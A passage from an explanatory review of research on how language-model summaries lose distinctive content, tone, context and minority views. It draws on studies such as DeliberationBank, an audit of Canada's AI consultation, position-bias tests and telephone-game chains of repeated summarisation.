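When Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite texts, as described earlier, the style became more uniform but the core content survived. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all published before ChatGPT's release. They give detailed results for two instructions, to rephrase the text and to correct its grammar, which makes twelve tests across the three models and two collections. The variance in style fell in eleven tests and rose only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

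The rewriting also weakened clues about who had written a text. The researchers trained programs to predict authors' characteristics from their original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. For the author's age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still well above the 0.490 for guessing. When the programs were wrong, they more often took authors for older people and for Democrats, so the rewritten texts had shifted towards a common voice.

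This is good evidence that form converges. It is also partly evidence against convergence in content, because the models could rewrite a text without reducing it to generic themes. But a summary, unlike a rewrite, has to leave things out. One of the study's instructions was to be concise, and the result looks more like a summary. In the original story, leather bindings hold the narrator's wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. GPT-3.5's concise version mentions only straps and a chair. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the idea that distinctive content disappears mainly when a model can't keep everything.

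### Changes of tone

A summary can also change how positive or negative a source sounds. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on summarising 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

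One customer's review of a tablet was labelled neutral, but GPT-3.5's summary of it was labelled negative. The customer was returning the tablet because it had too little storage. The summary kept the complaints and some of the praise, but dropped the remarks that the tablet was light, could be very fast and was still enjoyable most of the time.

Most changes in the reviews were towards neutral. Depending on the model, between 9.5% and 28.1% of summaries turned a positive or negative review into a neutral one, while only 2.4% to 3.1% turned a neutral review into a positive or negative one. The summaries were therefore more alike in tone than the reviews. This effect was much smaller for the interviews, where 11.2% to 15.5% of summaries moved to neutral and 9.7% to 11.5% moved away from it. So a model can often change the tone of individual texts without making the set much more uniform.

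These figures are probably rough. A labelling mistake can look like a change of tone, and the study has no human summaries to show how much tone people lose when they shorten a review. A general instruction again did little. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to avoid altering the sentiment or omitting any part of the text, the share of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

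### Omissions that change decisions

Losing a detail matters most when it changes what a reader would do. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on large American companies' documents, using 300 quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read the original and the summary separately, and judged whether each was good, bad or neutral news for investors.

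For the quarterly reports, the judging models reached a different judgment from the summary than from the original in 31.5% of cases. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models also changed their judgment in 7.0% of cases when they reread the original. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%. Even when summaries could run to 40 bullet points, judgments changed more often than on rereading.

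To find out what the summaries left out, the researchers split the reports into single facts. Headline facts gave the main results, while context facts gave the caveats, comparisons and expectations needed to interpret them. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. For example, a summary might report that sales rose but omit that they rose less than the company had expected.

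The researchers then put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed the judgment, which restored the original judgment in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16–19%, so roughly half of the improvement came from the context itself. Missing context can't be the only cause, because the summaries of earnings calls kept most of it and still changed about a quarter of the judgments.

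A more specific instruction helped, mainly on the quarterly reports. When the researchers told the model to keep the comparison, caveat or opposing signal needed to interpret each point, changed judgments on those reports fell from 31.5% to 21.2% under the same bullet-point limit. On earnings calls, they fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy without specifying what to keep, which may be why their request failed, although the two studies used different models and measured different things.

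The judgments came from models, so the study does not show that human investors would have changed their minds. But the lost information was useful in practice. In a commercial system for forecasting share returns, the correlation between forecasts and actual returns was about an eighth lower when the forecasts were based on ordinary summaries instead of the full documents.

The choice of summarising model mattered too. Lee and colleagues compared summaries by four models and found that summaries from any two models led to the same judgment only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made companies look better than the originals did, and others made them look worse. Models can therefore write similar summaries, as *References Matter* found, and still differ in the few facts that decide a question. This is a reason to use the same model for every source in a comparison, because if different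 models summarise company A and company B, a difference between the summaries may come from the models rather than the companies.

### When omissions make summaries alike

Dropping limits makes a summary less exact, but it doesn't always make a set of summaries more uniform. Of the medical abstracts Peters and Chin-Yee studied, 20 had broad conclusions and 80 had restricted ones, so two abstracts picked at random had a 68% chance of being the same type. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 produced 89 broad summaries and 11 restricted ones, for a chance of 80%. ChatGPT-4o produced 65 and 35, for a chance of 54%. By this crude measure, LLaMA's summaries were more uniform than the abstracts and ChatGPT's were more varied, though both models overgeneralised heavily.

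This measure ignores what the conclusions are about. Omissions hide differences in content more when the sources were already similar. Two trials of one drug may differ only in their doses, comparisons and patients, so summaries that leave these out become interchangeable. The three climate plans differ in what the cities intend to do. If a summary of plan B omits that hospitals are exempt from the ban on gas boilers, and a summary of plan A omits that nobody has to sell their home, readers will misunderstand both plans but can still tell them apart. The plans become hard to distinguish only when the summaries leave out the boiler ban and the home purchases altogether, or reduce them to phrases such as "cleaner heating" and "flood protection".

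## Whose views disappear when many sources are merged

When a language model merges hundreds of opinions into one summary, the summary usually reflects common opinions slightly better than unusual ones. DeliberationBank, a large experiment on summaries of public opinion, found this gap consistently. The pattern was more uneven in an audit of a Canadian government consultation, where the summaries matched critics' submissions far worse than most other submissions.

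### The DeliberationBank experiment

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank in October 2025. The researchers chose ten questions about current issues. Five have two clear sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five are open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

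Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Their only instructions were to write an overall summary and to give any statistics as percentages rather than counts. The prompt included no instruction to keep minority views, so the experiment shows what the models do by default.

Next, 4,500 other people judged the summaries, six per summary. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how well it reflected the judge's own perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Each judge also compared the summary with another on the same qualities. The models' input did not include the judges' opinions, so a high representativeness rating means the summary reflected the views of people like the judge.

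The researchers used 3,600 of these judgements to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, and kept the other 900 to test it. They then had 18 models summarise samples of 10 to 300 opinions, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in its sample.

### Two ways to define a minority

To find out whose opinions the summaries reflected least, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the United States, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once.

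The researchers defined minorities in two ways. First, they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes formed the self-reported minority, and those who said no or were unsure counted as the majority.

The second was to look for statistically unusual opinions. The researchers converted every opinion into an embedding, then grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic. Within each group, they calculated a local outlier factor for each opinion:

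local outlier factor = average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours / density around the opinion

Density measures how closely other opinions surround a given opinion in the embedding space. A factor of 1 means that the density around an opinion is the same as the average density around its neighbours, and a factor of 2 means that the density around its neighbours is twice as high on average. For tariffs, the researchers classed the 10% of opinions with the highest factors in each group as unusual.

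The two definitions pick out mostly different people. The overlap between the groups, measured as in the earlier test of shared points, was 0.09 for tariffs and 0.10 for AI. Two groups of 100 people drawn at random from the same 1,000 would have an overlap of about 0.05, so feeling unusual has little to do with writing something unusual. One person who reported being in a minority was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as did many others. Another made the rare argument that tariffs help restart public conversations about race, but did not report being in a minority.

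Neither definition identifies the less popular side of a debate. Suppose only 5% of people supported the tariffs, all for the same familiar reason. The statistical method would compare them only with each other, so it would count about a tenth of them as unusual, the same share as among the tariffs' opponents. The experiment therefore only indirectly tests what happens to positions that few people hold.

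### How large the gaps are

The summaries reflected the minority less well under every definition the researchers used. The table shows how far each group's average representativeness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below everyone else's.

| Group | Tariffs | How AI has changed life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported minority | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | About 0.02 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
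| Randomly chosen opinions | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

These gaps are larger than they look, because people's ratings of 1 to 5 correspond to scores of only 0.25 to 0.75. The researchers reserved scores outside that range for strong preferences in comparisons between summaries. One rating point equals 0.125, so the largest tariff gap is about two-thirds of a point. The gaps for unusual opinions are a quarter to a third of a point, and the 0.02 gap is about a sixth.

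Averaged over the four qualities, all 18 models scored between 0.55 and 0.62, so the largest tariff gap is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst models.

An average can also hide how unequal the losses are. A gap of 0.04 could mean that every unusual opinion lost a third of a point, or that a third of them lost a whole point and the rest lost nothing. The second case would matter more to the people affected.

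The researchers repeated the statistical test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each. The average gap was 0.036, and it ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so switching models would not have removed it. This gap was 34 times the one for randomly chosen opinions, which shows that the effect is not due to chance. But the ratio is a poor measure of the effect's size, because the gap for random opinions is close to zero and almost any real effect would be many times larger.

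The experiment also has no human summaries to compare against. A person reducing 1,000 opinions to a few paragraphs would probably leave out the rarest ones too, so some of the gap may come from shortening rather than from anything particular to language models.

### How far to trust the scores

The gaps depend on DeliberationJudge, which predicts people's ratings only moderately well. Its scores for representativeness had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings, which means they account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. For the other three qualities, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.49. Some of the remaining variation is probably unpredictable, because each rating came from one person and people differ.

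Ordinary LLM judges did worse. When the researchers gave them the same guidelines as the human judges, no model's ratings correlated above 0.4 with people's on any quality. Five worked examples brought GPT-5's correlation to 0.42 for representativeness, but only to 0.12 for informativeness. Predicting whether a stranger will feel represented seems much harder than checking whether a summary answers a specific question, a task on which GPT-4o usually agreed with people in Padmakumar and colleagues' test.

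Averaging over hundreds of opinions cancels out many of DeliberationJudge's random errors. If it consistently gave oddly worded opinions low scores, averaging would not correct that, and the scores could show a gap that people would not see. Having people rate summaries of their own opinions would settle whether such a gap is real.

DeliberationJudge also works poorly on new subjects. When the questions changed to phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation between its ranking of the summaries and people's fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Anyone using it on another consultation should first collect some human ratings on that subject.

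### Why 100 opinions are not enough

The summaries' average scores rose as the samples grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. The scores may instead have levelled off because the first 100 or so opinions already contained the common arguments. Further opinions on tipping would probably repeat earlier ones, so even a perfect summariser would gain little from them.

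A random sample of 100 people is too small to reliably include a view held by one person in 100. It has a 37% chance of missing the view entirely, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Missing the view would barely change the average score, because so few people hold it.

### Disagreement between news articles

News articles about one event can also disagree, and the DiverseSumm benchmark tests whether summaries keep those differences. It contains 245 news stories, each with ten articles and a set of questions that the articles answer differently. Padmakumar and colleagues used these same stories to test source coverage. The coverage figures given earlier came from GPT-4o, an older model, so current models may do better.

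Suppose ten articles cover a factory fire. Seven attribute it to an electrical fault, two report that the police suspect arson, and one quotes workers who blame missed inspections. A summary that mentions only the electrical fault matches most of the articles, so it might score well on an average like DeliberationBank's. But a test that checks for the other explanations would show that they are missing.

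A summary doesn't need to include every difference between articles. If an early article reports three injuries and later ones report eight, the lower figure is probably outdated. The workers' claim about inspections can't be dismissed as out of date, even though only one article mentions it. A good summary would include it and attribute it to the workers.

### A consultation on AI in Canada

Experiments cannot show what happens when a government relies on such a summary. In October 2025, Canada held a 30-day public consultation on its next national AI strategy. The department responsible, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), reports in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) that more than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the responses and identify common themes, and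 included some of the models' text in its report.

The report recommends strong safeguards in some passages and faster adoption with lighter regulation in others. Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, objects that it doesn't show how often people expressed these conflicting views, and calls the result a "false consensus". Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, makes a similar criticism. ISED published the responses, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched them for keywords on each topic and found a divided public.

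ISED's models sorted the responses into themes before anyone wrote the report. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, ISED said the sorting had a success rate of at least 90%. An average that high can still hide errors concentrated in minority views. If a tenth of the responses expressed unusual views, and the models misfiled all of them but sorted the rest correctly, the success rate would still be 90%. Reporting the rate for each theme would reveal this.

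Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared two parts of the official summary with the responses. The part on education and skills summarized 2,496 responses in only six sentences, and the part on safety and public trust summarized 2,757 in the same number. Mahajan used embeddings to score how well the summary covered each response, grouped the responses by meaning, and counted how many in each group scored below a cut-off.

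Low scores were concentrated among critics. In the group that criticised educational technology, 78.6% of responses fell below the cut-off, compared with 16.9% across all education groups. In the group that distrusted oversight of AI, 88.1% did, compared with 15.3% across all trust groups. The overall figures mean little because they depend on the cut-off. For education, moving it from half a standard deviation to two standard deviations reduced the share from 31.8% to 1.6%. The ranking of the groups stayed the same, so the concentration among critics is the more reliable finding.

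The education summary also made a disagreement look like agreement. It stated that respondents emphasised critical thinking, ethics and interdisciplinary skills over narrow technical training. In the responses closest to that sentence, people wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI. The summary turned their objection to AI training into a preference about emphasis, which many supporters of such training could accept. It also included the case for workforce skills but left out the opposing criticism of educational technology. GPT-4o-mini made these comparisons, and its judgements were fairly consistent over five runs, but a person should still check them.

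A response can score low even when the summary includes its view. The trust summary had a sentence about strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation, yet most of the distrustful responses fell below the cut-off. A sentence about a general attitude may not closely match the many specific complaints behind it. Length also matters, since the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after adjustment for other features of the text.

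Some people were also poorly covered on both topics. Of the 2,392 people who responded to both, 154 fell below the cut-off each time, compared with about 54 if the two results had been unrelated. Their writing style, as well as their opinions, may have contributed.

The first version of Mahajan's audit concluded that the official summaries covered the responses worse than a random baseline did. A later version compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length and found that the official ones had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The official summaries still covered critics much less well than they covered other respondents.

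It is unclear whether the models or the officials caused this. Attard-Frost notes that ISED's staff reviewed and refined the models' analyses, but that the department did not explain how or say which parts of the text the models wrote. The faults appeared in a process that used AI, but a report written by officials alone might have had them too.

### Should a summary reflect the majority?

A summary that gave every opinion equal space would be misleading. If 97 people support a plan and three oppose it, giving each side a paragraph would make them look evenly matched. So a lower score for a minority is not always a fault, but a summary can give a view less space without leaving it out.

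A summary gives a view proportionate coverage when it states the view and shows how common it is, whereas omission means the reader never learns of the view. Suppose City A asks 1,000 residents about its offer to buy 640 homes in the flood zone. 820 residents support the offer, 150 say the price is too low, and 30 say the buyout would break up a fishing community.

| Summary | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Residents support the offer." | Omits both objections |
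| "Residents support the offer, although some have concerns." | Hides what the objections are and how common they are |
| "Residents are divided over the offer." | Exaggerates the opposition |
| "82% support the offer, 15% say the price is too low, and 3% say it would break up a fishing community." | Covers every view in proportion |

The last summary is the longest but still a single sentence. It gives the fishing community only a few words, so those 30 residents might rate it as less representative than supporters would. DeliberationBank's scores don't separate this reasonable difference from the omission in the first summary. Detecting an omission requires a separate check of whether the summary states each view.

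Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that summaries of public debate should both preserve minority perspectives and match the real distribution of preferences. These aims can conflict in a short text. If space were strictly proportional to support, a view held by 3% of people would get nine words of a 300-word summary, enough for a clause, and a view held by 0.3% would get one word. A summary therefore needs a separate rule for deciding which views to include, though proportion can still guide how much space each one gets.

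The number of people who express a view is a poor guide to whether a summary should include it, for two further reasons. First, the people who respond to a consultation are rarely a fair sample of the public. By ISED's figures, 35% of the Canadian participants came from technology and cybersecurity. Second, some people stay away on purpose. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa describes a group that boycotted the consultation because it considered the survey biased, and notes that the official summary did not mention the controversy. Neither a person nor an AI could have recovered the boycotters' views from the responses alone.

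The other reason is that some points matter however few people make them. If one resident of City A reports that the flood map leaves out a street, the city needs to know even if the other 999 don't mention it, because the report could change a decision. One person in DeliberationBank used AI to help make kombucha. That comment is also unusual, but a national summary of how AI has changed people's lives loses little by leaving it out, because it wouldn't change any decision.

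Any short summary must leave out most of what people wrote, so a low share of retained ideas is weak evidence of bias. Mahajan found that the Canadian education summary matched only 13.2% of the key phrases in the responses, although 76.7% of its own key phrases matched something people had written. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the responses contained 2,272 different key phrases and the summary only 30, so even a fair summary would have shown a similar imbalance.

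The later version of the audit offers better evidence that the summaries could have improved. It used sentences from some of the responses to make summaries as long as the official ones, then tested them on other responses. These summaries had better coverage, both on average and for the worst-covered responses. Lack of space therefore can't fully explain the official summaries' low scores, although summaries made of respondents' own sentences may score higher because the measure is based on similarity to other responses.

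## How choosing what to include favours what sources share

A summary has room for only part of its source, and several ordinary ways of choosing that part favour points that other sources also contain. Summaries of different sources can therefore come out alike even if the summariser has no bias towards familiar ideas or wording.

### Ranking points by how many sources contain them

Suppose the summary of each climate plan has room for four points, and the summariser ranks points by how many of the three plans contain them. The three points that all the plans share rank first, so each summary has room for only one other point from its plan. The overlap between the summaries of plans A and B is then 3/5 = 0.60, as calculated earlier, compared with 0.33 for the full plans. If the summariser chose the four points at random, the overlap would be only about 0.21, so the rise comes from the ranking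 rather than the shortening.

A merged summary loses even more. With room for four points in total, it would contain the three shared points and one of the nine distinctive ones, so it would leave out everything distinctive about at least two of the cities.

Ranking points this way requires some information about other plans, which a model has when the request includes the whole set. A model that receives only plan A can't count points across the set, but its training text probably included many climate plans, and it may rank points by what such plans usually contain. Net zero would then rank highly in every summary. The calculation doesn't apply to a summariser that ranks each plan's points by that plan's own priorities, since the €180 million sea wall would come first for plan A.

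Summarisation programs used frequency as a guide long before language models. Nenkova and Vanderwende showed in 2005 that people also tend to include content that the sources repeat, according to *Summarizing Dialogic Arguments from Social Media* (2017), and their program SumBasic selects sentences partly by how common their words are. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) expresses the general idea as minimising the cross-entropy between a summary S and its sources D:

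CE(S, D) = −Σ P_S(t) × log₂ P_D(t)

Here P_S(t) is the share of the summary that covers topic t, and P_D(t) is the share of the sources that covers it. The three plans make 18 points in total, counting repeats. Each shared point accounts for 3/18 of them and adds log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, while each distinctive point accounts for 1/18 and adds log₂ 18, or 4.17 bits. A summary with three shared points and one distinctive point averages 2.98 bits per point, and one with two of each averages 3.38. A program that minimises cross-entropy would choose the summary with three shared points.

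Favouring what sources repeat is sensible for ten news articles about one event, where repetition suggests that a fact is important and probably true. It works badly for a comparison, because the reader wants to know how the sources differ.

Language models also tend to favour repeated content. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), which introduced the DiverseSumm benchmark, found that the more articles contained an answer, the more likely a summary was to include it. Models that read all ten articles at once did better on common answers. Models with less room for input, such as GPT-4 at the time, worked from five sentences from each article and did better on rare answers. Taking the same number of sentences from every article may have protected the rare answers, but the difference could also have come from the models themselves, since the two groups used different ones.

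*Gavel* (2026), a test of how well models summarise legal cases, found a similar weakness in its five best models. They did worst on rare items, such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases. A system that worked through the documents chunk by chunk found many more of the items, with recall 28.2 points higher than the models' summaries, so the documents did contain the information. But rare items also came up less often within a case's documents and usually appeared near the end, so any of these three features could explain why the models missed them.

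Other evidence suggests that models don't always favour what is common in a type of document. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studied summaries of 200 clinical trial abstracts. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently. Models may have learned that adverse effects matter in medicine, even though few abstracts mention them. Summaries may be more likely to omit a climate plan's unusual promises, which aren't widely recognised as important in the same way.

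### Tight length limits

Shared points take up a larger proportion of a shorter summary. If the summariser ranks points by frequency, the overlap between the summaries of plans A and B depends on how many points each summary has room for.

| Points per summary | What each summary contains | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three shared points | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 4 | Three shared points and one distinctive | 3/5 = 0.60 |
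| 5 | Three shared points and two distinctive | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 6 | The full plan | 3/9 = 0.33 |

In general, if two sources share s points and each summary has room for k, where k is at least s, the overlap is s / (2k − s). Raising the limit by one point reduces the overlap most when the limit is close to the number of shared points. Here, raising it from three to four reduces the overlap by 0.40, while raising it from five to six reduces it by only 0.10.

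*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* tested what models drop first by asking 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then measuring how fully each summary answered a set of questions about its source. The sources were trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts. For the trials, even the 10-word summaries usually covered the subject of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, so these details often needed a summary at least a third as long as the original. Studies of the same drug, like the two dulaglutide trials described earlier, often differ mainly in such details, so a tight word limit affects summaries of these studies most.

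Asking a model what it considers important is a poor way to predict what it will cut. When the researchers asked models to rate the importance of each question, the ratings did not match what the models kept in their summaries. What the models kept also correlated only weakly with the ratings of 18 experts. The 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

### One set of headings for every source

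Headings can make summaries more alike even when the model summarises each source separately. Suppose a user asks for a summary of each climate plan under "Emissions target", "Transport", "Public involvement" and "Buildings". The first three headings cover exactly what the plans share. Under "Buildings", the summary of plan A might include its ban on building on low land, and the summary of plan B its ban on gas boilers. The overlap is again 3/5 = 0.60, because the user selected mostly shared topics by choosing these headings, even though the model didn't compare or count anything.

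The sea wall is plan A's largest expense, but it doesn't fit under any of these headings. Plan C has no points about buildings, so it has nothing to go under that heading. If a model fills the gap with a vague sentence about greener buildings, it makes plan C look more like the others than it is.

When headings come from a collection's most common topics, what gets included again depends on frequency. Aghaebe and colleagues used a program that finds recurring topics to help choose seven aspects of film reviews: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. They then recorded each critic's opinion of each aspect as positive or negative. This suited their purpose of combining conflicting verdicts, but a fixed scheme can lose what is distinctive about a review. If a review is mostly about a film's music, the scheme has no aspect for its main point. Two critics who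 dislike the pacing, one because the film drags and the other because it rushes, get the same record for pacing.

### Conflicts settled during writing

When sources disagree, a model may pick one version without telling the reader. In the earlier example of the factory fire, most of the articles attribute the fire to an electrical fault, but a few point to other causes. If the model writes "an electrical fault caused the fire", it has chosen the version that most of the articles share, and the summary doesn't show that the others disagreed.

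Such conflicts are common in some kinds of text, such as film reviews. Aghaebe and colleagues found that, for about 40% of the films in their collection, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect. They compared several methods in which the language model reconciles the reviews as it writes with one that settles the disagreements first. In the second approach, a program looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a whole, and the model only puts those verdicts into words. Some models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement well while writing, but others did much worse. Settling the verdicts first gave more consistent results across models.

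Minimising disagreement can still drop a minority view. If three critics praise a film's pacing and two criticise it, calling the pacing "good" contradicts two critics, while calling it "bad" contradicts three. A program that adds up the disagreements would choose "good", as a majority vote would. Making this choice in a separate step lets a person see it and change the rule to report both views.

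### Position in the input

A model may also give more weight to text in certain positions. If it favours the opening of each document, separate summaries can converge, because reports often open with general commitments and leave the details for later. If all three climate plans begin with a mayor's foreword about net zero, their summaries may all begin with net zero. In a merged summary, favouring the first document instead gives that source's distinctive points an advantage over those of the other sources.

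Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested how the order of articles affects merged summaries of news about abortion. The study used 40 sets of three articles of similar length, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to represent all sides fairly and summarised each set in all six possible orders, so each article came first, second and third equally often. This produced 240 summaries.

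The summaries resembled whichever article came first more than the other two, a primacy effect. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context, an article scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. Position explained between 4% and 7% of the variation in scores. Scores did not differ significantly between second and third place, and position had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support. The first article may therefore have influenced how the summary framed the issue without displacing facts from the others.

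*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no such effect of position in summaries of public opinion. GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Scores for how well the summaries represented the opinions at each position in the list, averaged over groups of 20 neighbouring positions, showed no consistent trend.

The two results may not conflict, because the second test could easily have missed an effect like the one found in the first. If only the opening item benefits, averaging it with the next 19 would shrink an advantage of 0.04 to 0.002. Common opinions also recur throughout a list of 1,000, so a model that read only the first hundred might still represent the later ones well. But when three articles take different sides, the other two can't supply the view of a neglected one. A better test would move one rare opinion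 to different places in the list and check whether the summary mentions it.

Models may also have learned to give more weight to documents that come early. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) shuffled the input documents in several collections and found that quality changed significantly for only one. The documents in that collection were already partly sorted by relevance, so models trained on it may have learned to favour the early ones. Current models may have learned something similar from news pages and search results, which usually put the most important items first, but survey responses rarely have a meaningful order.

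Older studies found larger effects. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, the models that stayed closest to their sources drew more on the first and last articles than on the middle ones. Padmakumar and colleagues reduced this kind of imbalance in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 by selecting a varied set of points before writing the summary. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) tested 100 random orders of each set of inputs and found that a new order could reverse a summary's conclusion about whether a medical treatment worked.

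Newer models are better at finding information wherever it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and placed that document in five different positions. Averaged over four languages, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 8.0 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. They also found almost no position bias in models that reason at length before answering. But a summariser has to decide what matters without a question to guide it, so a model that can find a fact in any position might still leave it out of a summary.

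### Summaries of summaries

Long collections often don't fit into one request, so the model has to choose what to include more than once. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) describes two common methods. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk of text separately and then merges the summaries. In incremental updating, the model keeps one running summary and revises it as each new chunk arrives.

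Hierarchical merging can hide how common a view is, depending on how the sources are sorted into batches. Suppose 100 people respond to a consultation, ten of them make the same objection, and the model summarises the responses in ten batches of ten. If each batch contains one objector, the objection looks like an isolated comment, and all ten summaries may omit it. If all ten objectors are in one batch, the objection is unanimous there and will almost certainly reach the final stage.

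A running summary is hard on distinctive details for another reason. Every new climate plan restates the net-zero target, so the target has a fresh chance to enter the summary each time. The sea wall appears only in plan A, so it must survive every later rewrite. *ConCise* (2026) uses information theory to analyse this kind of loss. If Z is a fact from document k that no later document repeats, and σₖ is the running summary after that document, then for any later summary σₜ:

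I(Z; σₜ) ≤ I(Z; σₖ)

Here I is mutual information, as in *COSMIC*. Later summaries can lose information about the fact but can't regain it, because the model no longer has the source document. The inequality doesn't determine the rate of loss. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail would survive ten rewrites about 35% of the time.

Repeatedly merging summaries can also amplify errors. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) reduced this problem by giving the model relevant passages from the original text when it merged the summaries. This improved Llama 3.1 models' results on legal documents and stories.

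### What happens when models pass a text along

Psychologists have long studied retelling with a version of the telephone game, in which each person passes on a story heard from the last. People in these chains favour some kinds of content, such as negative or stereotypical information. Language models that summarise the same stories show many of the same preferences, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, so some of the losses in a chain of summaries may not be unique to AI.

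Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, brought this design to chains of language models. They started with 20 texts written by people and had models rephrase them, continue them or take inspiration from them, 50 times in a row. To test for convergence, they measured properties such as positivity and length, then fitted a line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

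final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same expected value, I, whatever its starting text. The researchers call such an end point an attractor. Attractors were stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. The experiment is good evidence that repeated processing can make different texts alike in tone and style, but the researchers did not track which facts survived.

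In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tracked whether facts survived repeated processing, mostly translation. Small models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain of translations through Thai, a news report began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell onto a car worth £50,000. It ended with a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after hitting a large rock. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly, and stricter instructions and a lower temperature also reduced the loss. In a smaller test with 30 news articles, repeated rephrasing lost facts too.

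Rephrasing and translation are meant to keep everything, so these experiments show little about how models choose what to include. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, came closer to summarising by asking Gemini 3.0 Flash to share only the important parts of a text with the next model. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. A 195-word news article about library renovations began with 26 details, such as names, dates and figures, and ended with an average of 8.8. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the text was fairly stable after that.

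The final texts were only about 50 words long, with one tracked detail for every 6 words, compared with one for every 7.5 in the original. The model had mostly deleted details rather than made them vaguer. The city's name survived in every chain, while percentages, quotations and words expressing doubt soon disappeared.

Texts that started out different also became more alike. Ten passages made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least confident shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The passages contained the same facts from the start, so only their tone converged, but a reader comparing real studies would lose a useful sign of how strong each one's evidence was.

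Another of the experiments shows how competition for space affects weaker arguments. When a text about housing contained only the environmental case for building more apartments, an average of 34% of that argument's key ideas remained at the end of the chain. When the text also contained three other arguments, only 14% did. Across eight arguments on two issues, competition reduced the share of key ideas that remained by about 15 percentage points for arguments the researchers had classed as weaker, and by about 3 for stronger ones. With so few arguments, this difference could be due to chance.

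Ordinary summaries don't go through 100 steps, but much of the loss came early. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt had half-lives of one to three steps, so a collection merged two or three times could lose many of them.

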